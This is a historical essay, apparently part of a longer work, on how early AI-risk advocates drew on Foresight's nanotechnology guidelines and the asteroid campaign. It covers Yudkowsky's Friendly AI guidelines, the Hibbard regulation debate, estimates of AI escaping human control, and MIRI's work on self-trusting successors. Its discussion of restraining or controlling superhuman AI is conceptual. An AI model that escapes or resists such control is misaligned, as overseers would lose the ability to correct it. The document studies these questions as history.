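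Peterson also argued for moving quickly, while a project to build molecular machines would still have to be large enough for other countries to detect and monitor. In later decades, better tools would let people do the same work in places that were hard to watch. The same reasoning favors an early ban over a late one, but she rejected bans altogether, as she had in *Unbounding the Future*.

Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice, replied that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines and that the federal program's technical goals did not include them. She wanted money to study nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into cosmetics and which can enter the body in unusual ways. Peterson agreed that this work needed more money.

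Kurzweil found the record of computer viruses reassuring because they had done only limited damage even though the software industry was almost unregulated. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, objected that a physical replicator, unlike a computer virus, could spread through the living world. Kurzweil also told the committee that making anything large from tiny machines would require some form of self-replication, a claim Phoenix and Drexler disputed the following year.

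Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, then used his five minutes to talk about machines and altered humans more intelligent than people. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe". He said that less than ten years had passed between Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He asked each witness how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years (2029), Colvin 45 (2048), and Peterson 25 to 30 (2028–2033). Winner said he hoped it would never happen, and asked why the public should pay to create its successors.

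Peterson said she was surprised the question had come up. Colvin later said such possibilities were too distant to study with much accuracy. Rohrabacher, who had scolded NASA for spending so little on asteroids, worried more that sociologists would hinder the scientists.

### The 2003 Act and the 2006 review

When the committee revised the bill, Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, asked it to reserve 5 percent of the research money for studying social and ethical effects. Their colleagues voted the proposal down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). The committee accepted an amendment from Sherman that added the possible development of "non-human intelligence" to the subjects for study, SpaceNews reported.

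Freitas and Merkle write that Peterson and Kurzweil advised on amendments to the bill and that the Foresight Guidelines helped shape the wording of one. The bill the House passed in May called for a study of "safe nanotechnology", including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies.

President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on December 3, 2003. The act authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. It required the federal nanotechnology program to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also allowed for citizens' panels, which Winner had recommended.

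The final law kept the safety study, although *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* states that it was dropped. Section 5(c) ordered the National Research Council to consider whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, and it kept every subject on the House's list except the distribution of molecular manufacturing, meaning who should be allowed to have it. The list included encryption, which suggests that someone involved in drafting it had read Foresight's guidelines. Foresight had won roughly what the astronomers in the asteroid campaign won in 1990, a request from Congress for a study.

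Peterson's own request fared worse. Congress ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as soap does when it forms a film, whereas Drexler's machines would force molecules into place. Reynolds complained that researchers had already demonstrated self-assembly, and compared the study to asking whether computer chips were feasible.

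The National Research Council published its findings in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*. Its committee interpreted the question broadly enough to include Drexler's proposals. It found that theorists could make calculations about such manufacturing systems, but that nobody could reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could support the long-term vision with experiments. Its discussion of safety concentrated on the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment. The committee's conclusion about feasibility was reasonable given the evidence, but it neither endorsed Drexler's proposals, as Foresight had hoped, nor refuted them clearly enough to end the argument.

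The Act's spending authorizations ran through 2008, but many of its other provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Two decades after the Act passed, the amended text of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023) still included the instruction to consider AI that exceeds human capacity.

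## 1999–2003: What the Singularity Institute took from Foresight

Nearly four years before Congress mentioned superhuman AI in a nanotechnology law, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world and wanted to build a superhuman AI in time to prevent it. He came to see AI itself as a danger only gradually, in the years around the founding of the Singularity Institute.

### Nanotechnology as a deadline

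In 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. His realistic date for a superhuman AI was 2020, after the expected war, although he thought his own project might succeed by 2006 if everything went well.

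In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky proposed a way to reach the "Singularity", by which he meant the technological creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time to make the next redesign. He announced the plan on the Extropians list on January 1, 2000, with a target date of 2010, though he wrote in the plan that 2005 would be better.

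These targets were deadlines. Yudkowsky separately estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and no other technology sped it up. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. Allowing for progress since then, he put the midpoint of his own estimate at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier after a series of breakthroughs and large investments. He expected AI in 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040. By these estimates, AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. Copying minds was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he saw no chance of it arriving first.

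Yudkowsky feared war much more than gray goo. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that helped explain why the Cold War never became open war between the superpowers, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits. He pictured several powerful organizations rushing to develop military uses, trying to keep the technology from everyone else, and immediately using it for blackmail or attack, though he admitted that he found the specific steps hard to imagine. His timetable depended on this war and on a date that began with one remark by Drexler.

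He compared possible actions by how much each would change the odds. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 percent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 percent. Another leads to war with a probability of 20 percent and to the Singularity with 45 percent. Suppose the Singularity counts as +1, war as −1 and anything else as 0:

0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

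0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

The other action is better, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky said he relied on rough magnitudes and never did the arithmetic. But he used this reasoning to argue that people who preferred copied human minds to AI should not sabotage AI projects, because infighting would delay both and make war more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky," he wrote about the kind of Singularity humanity would get.

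Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. Some people would have to survive in space stations, away from the danger. He thought the most effective preparation was to design an AI in advance to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Such a program could make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov.

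### From any AI to a Friendly one

The plan called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to support the work. Yudkowsky estimated that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of it. He was extremely reluctant to found it himself, because he wanted to design the AI and thought someone else would be better at running an organization, but he and the Atkinses founded it within seven months.

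By September 2000 much of the plan was out of date. Yudkowsky had wanted volunteers around the world to develop the basic software openly. He had expected companies to then adopt and improve it, because AI tools would make their own programs cheaper to write. He now thought a small private team could design the seed AI by itself.

That same month he paused the design to write what he expected to be a short paper on making the AI friendly. He announced the first version the following April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The paper had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the design. In it he classified AI as an existential risk and wrote that the future of humanity depended on getting Friendliness right.

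Timelines dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to 2000–2003, when he realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His opinion of computing power also changed. At the start of 2000, an AI built by brute force was his best fallback. By 2001 he worried that faster computers would let people build an AI without understanding it well enough to make it friendly. In 2003 he wrote that the largest computers were the most dangerous for this reason.

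The change was still incomplete when the institute published its guidelines in June 2001. Yudkowsky believed that people abuse power because they evolved a tendency to do so, and that an AI would not have this tendency unless somebody put it there. He therefore saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to become superintelligent as fast as it could. He also still thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology.

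### The Foresight Gatherings

Yudkowsky found many of his early readers among Foresight's supporters. On May 18, 2000, ten weeks before the Singularity Institute was founded, he released a new version of his design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. According to Timelines, he rushed it out in time for the Foresight Gathering, a meeting of the nanotechnology institute's supporters. On April 18, 2001, he released the draft on Friendly AI, and in *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, an item on Foresight's news site, he said he hoped to discuss it at that weekend's Gathering.

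On its news pages that spring, the Foresight Institute called Yudkowsky a "Senior Associate", a title it also gave Ray Kurzweil. It published his announcement that the Singularity Institute had become a tax-exempt charity and could accept deductible donations. In the same item, it invited readers to a special interest group on the Singularity at the Gathering. Brian Atkins (2001) told the Extropians list that Yudkowsky would probably be unavailable for four days because of the event. The following Tuesday, Anne Marie Tobias (2001), who had joined the list about a week earlier, wrote that she had met several members at the Gathering.

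These messages are good evidence that the two groups drew on the same circle, though they don't show how many people belonged to both. The reading list in *Creating Friendly AI* is also good evidence. Yudkowsky recommended only two online texts specifically about Friendly AI: "Ethics for Machines" by J. Storrs Hall, which was on a Foresight web server, and a criticism of Hall's essay.

Drexler was also a personal model. Yudkowsky had been thinking about nanotechnology since he was eleven, and in the 2000 plan he wrote that he aspired "to be the Drexler of transhuman AI". He suggested seeking Drexler's endorsement as part of a larger effort to get to know independent nanotechnology laboratories such as Zyvex, so that he and his allies would have early access to any breakthrough. Drexler endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. By then Yudkowsky still needed credibility, but he had less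 need of the laboratories because he expected AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky knew the comparison with Drexler could hurt him. In April 2001 the journalist Declan McCullagh wrote about the institute in "Making HAL Your Pal". Yudkowsky complained that McCullagh had written too much about his unusual life and too little about his ideas. In his reply, which McCullagh published as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001), Yudkowsky said he tried never to point out that people had mocked Einstein and Drexler too, because crackpots said it so often.

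This circle had other influences besides Foresight. Popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec brought the institute some of its early supporters, and Yudkowsky referred readers who wanted to understand the Singularity to the novelist Vernor Vinge. Of these influences, only Foresight was an organization that met every year and published safety rules for a technology that did not yet exist.

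### Two sets of guidelines

The Singularity Institute published its *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* about a year after Foresight released its own rules. Yudkowsky had certainly read Foresight's version, because he quoted one of its design rules in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he published a day after the guidelines as background to them. He used the rule as a contrast with his own work, not as a model for it, but it was the example he chose when discussing safety rules for a dangerous future technology. He probably took the form of the guidelines from Foresight, though their content was very different.

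Foresight's drafters mostly wanted to limit what a machine could do. For example, making a replicator depend on an artificial vitamin would stop it from running away, even if the rest of it was badly built. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain a superhuman AI by force. He called the search for unbreakable restraints an "adversarial attitude", and argued that if an AI stopped wanting to be friendly, its programmers had already lost. He therefore wrote recommendations about how an AI should acquire and correct its own goals.

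Several of the numbered recommendations concern the "supergoal", the ultimate goal that gives an AI's other goals their purpose. Hibbard discussed four of these recommendations. Recommendation 3 covers changes to the supergoal's content. Recommendation 4 relies on judgments about what is "valid" and "good", and recommendation 5 relies on what the programmers intended. Recommendation 7 deals with the possibility that the AI is mistaken.

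The basic idea was that the AI should treat its current goal as a guess about what friendliness really is, and treat its programmers' statements as evidence about that. Suppose an AI is 80 percent sure that some action is friendly, and expects its programmers to be right about such questions 95 percent of the time. A programmer then says that the action is harmful. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the AI's confidence should become

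(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The AI would drop the action without anyone having to overpower it. If it had treated its original goal as certain, nothing a programmer said could have changed that goal.

Programmers also make mistakes, and an AI that believed everything they told it would inherit those mistakes. Recommendation 5 was therefore to build an AI that could model the process that created it. Such an AI might find and correct parts of its goal that came from a programmer's unconscious prejudice or an error in the code. Yudkowsky hoped it would eventually understand why people hold their moral views, so that its behavior would not depend on its programmers' opinions.

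The institute wanted developers to add some of these features before they strictly needed them, so that later, more capable versions would be compatible. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a rough schedule in which the AI would have to be able to keep improving its own understanding of friendliness by the time a sudden leap to superintelligence was even remotely possible. As a further safeguard, the programmers could ask it to wait while they caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent".

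This was a much less mature document than Foresight's. Nobody could test either set of rules on the machines it was written for, but an engineer could at least understand what Foresight meant by encrypting a blueprint or withholding a vitamin. Yudkowsky conceded in 2003 that his theory was incomplete, and that he still had to explain words such as "good" entirely in terms of the physical world, the information an AI receives and the computations it can perform.

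### Why AI should come first

Yudkowsky set out his policy views in chapter 6 of *Creating Friendly AI*, beginning with the claim that society can sometimes choose which technology to develop first but can never stop developing technology altogether. He argued that people who think they can avoid every danger may run into a worse one. They might turn down an option with a 20 percent risk of extinction in favor of one with a 5 percent chance of escaping all risk and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk. The overall risk of the second option is about 86 percent.

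He then argued that a Friendly AI could help protect people from nanotechnology, for instance by designing defenses while refusing to design weapons, but that nanotechnology, even in safe hands, would do little to make AI safe. He therefore wanted to confront AI first, and this order mattered more to him than which technology was more dangerous.

The order in which AI and nanotechnology arrive could affect humanity's chance of survival. Suppose each technology, arriving on its own, has a 30 percent chance of ending humanity, and a Friendly AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology to 5 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then about 67 percent (0.70 × 0.95) if AI comes first and 49 percent (0.70 × 0.70) if nanotechnology comes first.

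This assumes that hurrying does not make the AI more dangerous. If the rush raised the risk from AI to 50 percent, the chance of survival with AI first would be 0.50 × 0.95, or about 48 percent, and developing AI first would have no advantage. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that a slower project would not be safer, and he found it in the growth of computing power.

In March 2001 a single chip could perform about a billion operations a second, and that number doubled every couple of years. He argued that a programmer with more computing power needs less insight to build an AI, because crude methods can work on a faster machine. Faster hardware would not make it much easier to build a friendly AI, though, because friendliness depends on design and understanding. At first, only exceptional researchers would be able to build an AI, and he hoped they would also be able to handle the problem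 of friendliness. Later, any good programmer might be able to build one, and eventually somebody might do it by accident.

He concluded that a Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers became powerful enough to run one. This was a reason for haste, but it rested on his hope that the ability to build AI and the ability to make it friendly go together. He also didn't account for what researchers might learn about friendliness with more time. Delay would be harmful only if understanding of safety grew more slowly than the number of people able to build an AI.

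Yudkowsky did not expect safety to slow a project down much. He predicted that friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI, so a careful team could keep up with a careless one. But if computers became powerful enough for people to produce AI by artificial evolution, he expected friendliness to take up most of the effort, and a team that skipped it would win. In that case, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

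### What an inspector could check

Yudkowsky's most original objection to regulation started from Foresight's rule that a replicator carrying its own blueprint should store it in encrypted form. An inspector could check this fairly easily, because encryption is a property of the device. They could change one symbol in the stored blueprint and see whether it decoded into nonsense. Checking whether an AI project had included some of the design features Yudkowsky recommended would be harder but still possible.

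Other requirements concerned the programmers' own minds. When a programmer tells an AI why something is good, the AI takes the explanation as evidence about morality. If the programmer has invented a flattering reason for something he simply wants, the AI learns something false. It may discover this years later and doubt the rest of what it was taught. No inspector can find the problem by reading the code, because the programmer may sincerely believe his explanation.

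Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is built from parts that people can understand and change separately. Good programmers would do this anyway, and bad ones would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that courts could enforce objectively and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI.

This argument is convincing up to a point, but few safety laws guarantee anything. Building codes prevent some collapses even though they cannot ensure that an architect is honest with himself. A rule requiring developers to report large projects, or to wait before running a new system, would have been much easier to check than friendliness itself. Yudkowsky was arguing against laws that would enforce his theory or a rival one, and his argument is weaker against these more modest rules.

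He had other reasons to expect bad rules. Nearly every proposal he had heard called for some feature that nobody could remove or override, like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought such rules appealed to people because they sounded absolute. Legislators would probably see loopholes in the features he considered essential, such as an AI's ability to revise its own goals. Once they had adopted a theory, politics would make it hard for researchers to improve it.

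A board of distinguished scientists would have the same trouble. Yudkowsky expected the most capable researchers to be running the most advanced projects, so the board would usually know less than the people it supervised. It would help only if so many projects were near the front that at least one was less competent than the board, and if the benefit of supervising that project outweighed the harm to the others. He preferred informal pressure from colleagues who understood the subject.

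Yudkowsky had opposed regulation before he worked out any of this. In the 2000 plan he wanted to resist regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries, preparing to move the project to Australia or even China, and having volunteers ready to work anonymously if governments banned it. His email signature at the time included "Voting for Libertarians". The objection about inspection may still be sound, but it strengthened a view he already held. In his reply to McCullagh he predicted that the government would quite possibly "interfere and mess up the Singularity".

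### Why not a ban

Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment, as Foresight had, mainly because he thought somebody would break the ban. He objected to Bill Joy's repeated use of the word "we", arguing that humanity was not united enough to make such a decision and that, if it were, it could more easily end world hunger. He suggested that anyone who thought the world could give up advanced computing should first persuade it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

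He accepted that bans can sometimes limit the use of a technology. A public backlash might keep human cloning rare, secretive and expensive, even if a few laboratories continued. That would count as a success, because a few clones would not change society much. By contrast, he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", because a single group that built either could change the whole world. A ban on them would have to work everywhere and permanently.

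Yudkowsky thought growing computing power made the problem worse. While law-abiding countries held back, computers would continue to improve, putting AI within reach of governments that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of one person working in a basement. Meanwhile, the ban would have stopped researchers from publishing and discussing ideas about friendliness. Foresight writers had also warned that a ban would drive work underground, and Yudkowsky added that the work would become easier to do badly every year.

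He assumed, however, that nobody could control the supply of computers. He dismissed the possibility in a sentence or two, although he knew from his own plan that advanced chip factories kept getting more expensive. Expensive factories are few and hard to hide, which would make chips more practical to restrict than ideas.

### Selective support

That left selective support, which meant helping the preferred technology along. Its great advantage was that it worked on a small scale. Each additional donor or programmer could help a project a little, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has the political power to pass one. The institute applied this strategy by starting its own Friendly AI project, trying to persuade other AI projects to take friendliness seriously, and spreading *Creating Friendly AI* as widely as it could.

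Like Foresight, the Singularity Institute warned about a technology while trying to bring it about, because both groups thought well-meaning developers should stay ahead of careless or hostile ones. Foresight had for years held conferences and awarded prizes for progress toward nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute went further by proposing to build the technology itself.

In practice the institute accelerated very little in its first few years, and it supported Friendly AI mostly by writing about it. In April 2001 Yudkowsky told McCullagh that the institute had no code and was begging for money to start writing some. It began work on a programming language called Flare that July and canceled it in 2003.

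The strategy also had a risk that Yudkowsky did not fully address. Someone who learned from the institute that superhuman AI was possible and immensely powerful might decide to build it and ignore friendliness. He expected and hoped that those trying hardest to build it would be more aware of the problem than most, but he offered little evidence for this.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin posted his critique to two AI mailing lists on May 9, 2003, a month after Brad Sherman asked witnesses at the House nanotechnology hearing about superhuman intelligence. One was SL4, where Yudkowsky's circle discussed the Singularity. In the list's discussion of testimony before Sherman's committee, Hibbard had noticed that members disliked the idea of regulation.

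Hibbard argued that the institute was worrying about the wrong people. Individual researchers might have the crucial ideas and good intentions, but wealthy organizations would buy those ideas, read them in public journals or, in the case of governments, seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. Corporations would design them for profit, and governments for political and military power. He thought the most dangerous systems would be those able to form close relationships with huge numbers of people.

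He concluded that only a strong public movement could force such organizations to serve everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments regulate cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also thought the vague terms in the institute's guidelines would help the organizations he feared, because a company could define "good" or "mistaken" to suit itself and claim to have followed the recommendations.

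Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger was an accident. Hibbard was worried about who would choose an AI's values, but Yudkowsky did not think anyone yet knew how to give an AI the values they had chosen. He thought a company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would probably get something different and die along with everyone else. Anyone who understood the problem well enough to succeed, he argued, would also know how to choose values that represented humanity fairly, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would be petty enough to use a superintelligence for private gain.

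That last step is the weakest part of his reply, because technical understanding does not make people generous, and even well-meaning experts work for employers who may not share their aims. He argued more convincingly that controlling the owners would not help if nobody could control the machine.

Less than two years after publishing his guidelines, Yudkowsky also wrote that he could not produce rules that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood the subject well enough to have written the same rules. The guidelines could not force friendliness on someone who opposed it, and he had little hope for people who were only casually interested. Foresight had hoped that insurers, investors and suppliers would push reluctant companies to comply, but Yudkowsky thought his own guidelines could help only people who were already committed.

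This dispute reflected a disagreement about how quickly AI would advance. Hibbard expected AI to affect society through powerful organizations, like other technologies. Yudkowsky was concerned with an AI that would improve itself so quickly that the first such AI would decide the outcome. He said he might regard the dispute as ordinary politics if AI did not behave that way. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* alongside Drexler, also suggested that the expected speed of change was a key point in the debate.

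On May 26 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said nobody had ever met this challenge. Hibbard answered three days later that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate AI, and that he argued for regulation because unsafe AI was highly probable without it. He did write a draft regulation at the institute's request.

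Each man had found a real gap in the other's position. Yudkowsky had no plan for a rich, competent organization that was uninterested in his advice, and Hibbard at first demanded a law without being able to say what it should require. Hibbard was right about who the owners would be, since the leading AI systems now belong mostly to large companies and reach enormous numbers of people, but this does not settle whether the greater danger comes from the owners' intentions or from their inability to control what they build.

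The institute did not change its view of politics at the time. When it published a new theory of friendliness in 2004, Hibbard complained in *SIAI CV critique* that it still discounted political struggles before the Singularity. Yudkowsky later asked people to replace their links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to a newer introduction.

In the table below, "copied" means that the institute did the same thing as Foresight and that Yudkowsky knew about Foresight's version. It does not rule out other influences.

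| | Foresight Institute | Singularity Institute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Prepared safety rules before anyone could build the machines | Did the same for AI | Copied |
| Form of the rules | Published guidelines for developers | Published guidelines for developers about a year later | Probably copied |
| Danger from nanotechnology | A reason to prepare for nanotechnology | A reason to build AI first | Changed |
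| Source of safety | Limits on what a machine can do | An AI that wants to be friendly and can correct its goals | Changed |
| Helping the technology along | Conferences and prizes for other people's research | Its own AI project, plus persuasion of others | Changed |
| Pressure on developers | Insurance, access to tools and possible laws later | Persuasion and informal pressure from informed colleagues | Changed; legal enforcement rejected |
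| Bans | Opposed, because work would continue in secret | Opposed for the same reason, and because computers would keep improving | Shared view, with an added argument |

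## 2002–2026: Lessons later AI risk advocates drew

Yudkowsky had read Foresight's rules before he wrote his own. The asteroid campaign was just as visible at the time. NASA made its promise in 1998 and astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999, so anyone starting a group in 2000 to warn about a future catastrophe had a recent success to study. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to define the danger from AI in those years, both mentioned asteroids as a risk to compare with other risks, rather than the astronomers' campaign as a model.

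### Tenth on a list of eleven

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom ranked eleven ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out, roughly from most to least likely. He offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and gray goo sixth. Asteroids and comets came tenth, ahead of only runaway global warming. Bostrom thought an object would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometers wide to wipe out humanity.

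He put asteroids near the bottom because humanity had already survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years but had no such record with new technologies. He also saw a weakness in this argument. People can only live on a planet that has escaped destruction so far, so a long history of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Bostrom wrote that some of the lesser existential risks could be reduced fairly cheaply, and suggested more money for two asteroid programs, one of them NASA's. He did not discuss how the astronomers had won their funding, or suggest that people worried about AI should follow their example. His own political advice was far more ambitious, and included an international framework for sharing the costs of reducing existential risks. He thought that in an extreme case a coalition might have to use force against a country that insisted on developing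 assemblers without controls.

His connections to the nanotechnology circle are much easier to document. He presented an early version of the paper at Foresight's April 2001 Gathering, where Yudkowsky had hoped to discuss his own draft on Friendly AI, and he thanked Freitas and Brian Atkins for comments. The safeguards he listed against gray goo, including an artificial feedstock and designs that stop working if they mutate, closely resemble Foresight's. He also argued for "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Like Yudkowsky, and for the same reason, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace the first decade of existential-risk studies to a transhumanist or techno-utopian outlook, which was much more common at Foresight than among astronomers.

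In a draft chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) contrasted AI with asteroids. He wrote that statistics on past impacts let people assign a small yearly probability to an asteroid strike, but that nothing similar exists for AI. He thought this made AI more worrying. Without a known rate, he also could not use the astronomers' best tool, which was to compare the risk with everyday dangers such as airplane crashes.

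Neither of these passages treats the asteroid campaign as something to imitate, so neither is evidence of deliberate copying. AI risk advocates may still have admired the campaign privately or remarked on it on a mailing list.

### From neglected danger to favorite success

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that Eric Klien started in 2002, addressed all three dangers through programs such as AsteroidShield, NanoShield and AIShield. Robert Freitas wrote its NanoShield proposal with Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute. The foundation mostly published proposals and assembled a very large board of advisers. Its programs are good evidence that people who worried about one of these dangers often worried about the others, but weaker evidence that they learned how to campaign from one another.

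Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, discussed all three dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). At that point the asteroid survey was unfinished, and Posner thought the United States was spending too little on it. One of his tools was to run a cost-benefit analysis backwards. If a government spends sensibly, then dividing its spending on a danger by the loss it would avoid gives the probability that it must have in mind. Suppose an impact would cost $600 trillion and NASA spends $4 million a year:

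$4 million / $600 trillion = 1/150,000,000 per year

Morrison's group put the yearly chance of a global catastrophe at about 1 in 500,000, which is 300 times higher. By this calculation, officials either thought the astronomers were badly wrong or were not taking the danger seriously enough. But the calculation can mislead when a remedy is cheap. If $4 million a year pays for nearly all the useful searching, spending more would be wasteful, however terrible the catastrophe.

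Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković then edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which had chapters on comets and asteroids, nanotechnology and AI. Baum (2009) reviewed the book and divided the dangers into natural events (including asteroids), unintended consequences (including AI and infectious disease) and hostile acts.

Writers on existential risk began to cite NASA's asteroid survey as a success once it had found most of the large asteroids. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the chance of an impact in an average century with the chance in the next century, given what astronomers knew by then.

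| Diameter of asteroid | Share found | Chance in an average century | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 kilometers | about 95 percent | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| More than 10 kilometers | more than 99 percent | 1 in 1.5 million | less than 1 in 150 million |

About 5 percent of the asteroids in the smaller group are still undiscovered, so the remaining chance is 1/6,000 × 0.05, or 1 in 120,000. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, also cited the survey in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as proof that people can reduce the risk of extinction when they decide to.

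Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet and 1 in 10 from AI that escapes human control. The asteroid estimate rests largely on measured orbits and the AI estimate on his own judgment, so the 100,000-fold difference is only as reliable as the AI estimate.

The survey was also an unusual form of prevention, because it lowered the estimated risk without stopping any asteroids. Studying an AI system would lower the estimated risk in the same way only if the system's future behavior were already settled, as an asteroid's path is, and researchers could calculate it.

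### Muehlhauser's warning from nanotechnology

By 2016 Open Philanthropy was funding research on the risks of AI and wanted to know how other young fields had grown. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as he saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and looked quickly at the others, which included neoliberal economics, the conservative legal movement, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He did not write up the asteroid survey.

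He discussed molecular nanotechnology together with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both fields had grown very slowly. He wrote that this might simply be because their central claims were doubtful, but he also noticed that advocates in both fields had courted the public before doing much technical work. Established scientists resented seeing an unproven idea get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money. The advocates made matters worse by being dismissive of the neighboring science, which in Drexler's case was chemistry. This offended the people most likely to supply recruits and research funding, who then worked to keep the advocates out.

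Muehlhauser's evidence is better for cryonics than for nanotechnology. He describes scientists who threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels and urged a California regulator to shut cryonics companies down, though the account comes from a cryonics supporter. For nanotechnology, he mainly mentions that Drexler was largely absent from the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He also dates the initiative to 2003 and credits it to Bush, although Clinton announced it in 2000. He acknowledges that all this is rough and says he is very unsure whether either mistake made much difference.

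The dates partly support his doubts. Drexler published a technical paper on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*, although chemists had no detailed book until 1992. The astronomers Chapman and Morrison also went to the public early, publishing a popular book in 1989, five years before their *Nature* paper comparing impacts with other dangers. Some colleagues resented the publicity, but it did not make outsiders of the two, who were established planetary scientists drawing on published work about craters and orbits. Writing for the public first may therefore do little harm to people whom scientists in neighboring fields already trust. Foresight's early supporters came mostly from computing, and few chemists had reason to trust them.

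Two of Muehlhauser's other cases bear on AI. In bioethics, philosophers, theologians and others took over a subject that American doctors had neglected. He estimated that $10–20 million from private donors in the late 1960s and 1970s probably played a major part. Neoliberal economists spent decades preparing ideas that governments adopted when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited the alternatives, roughly as Kingdon's theory would predict. But businesses and wealthy people stood to gain from those ideas and paid to spread them. Muehlhauser doubted that the same strategy would work as well for a cause without such backers.

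### MIRI turns to mathematics

Muehlhauser knew the problem from experience, having run the Singularity Institute from 2011 to 2015. The institute had done some of the things he later warned about. It had spent years on popular writing and public conferences, and Yudkowsky had compared the hopes of some early neural-network researchers to alchemy. Neural networks later became the basis of the leading AI systems. The institute's view of politics had changed little since 2001. The 2010 paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, still held that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce and favored promoting Friendly AI.

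In 2013 the institute cut back its outreach and concentrated on mathematics. Its staff said it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University in December 2012, and the two organizations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. The institute's training in clear thinking had also moved to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. Losing its two best-known outreach projects gave the institute an obvious reason to specialize in research, whatever its leaders thought about nanotechnology.

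One of the first problems it worked on was how an AI could trust an improved version of itself. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same logic, the program has to prove that its own logic is reliable, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot do this in general. The program could approve a successor that used a weaker logic, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the chain of successors would eventually end. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle and some partial ways around it.

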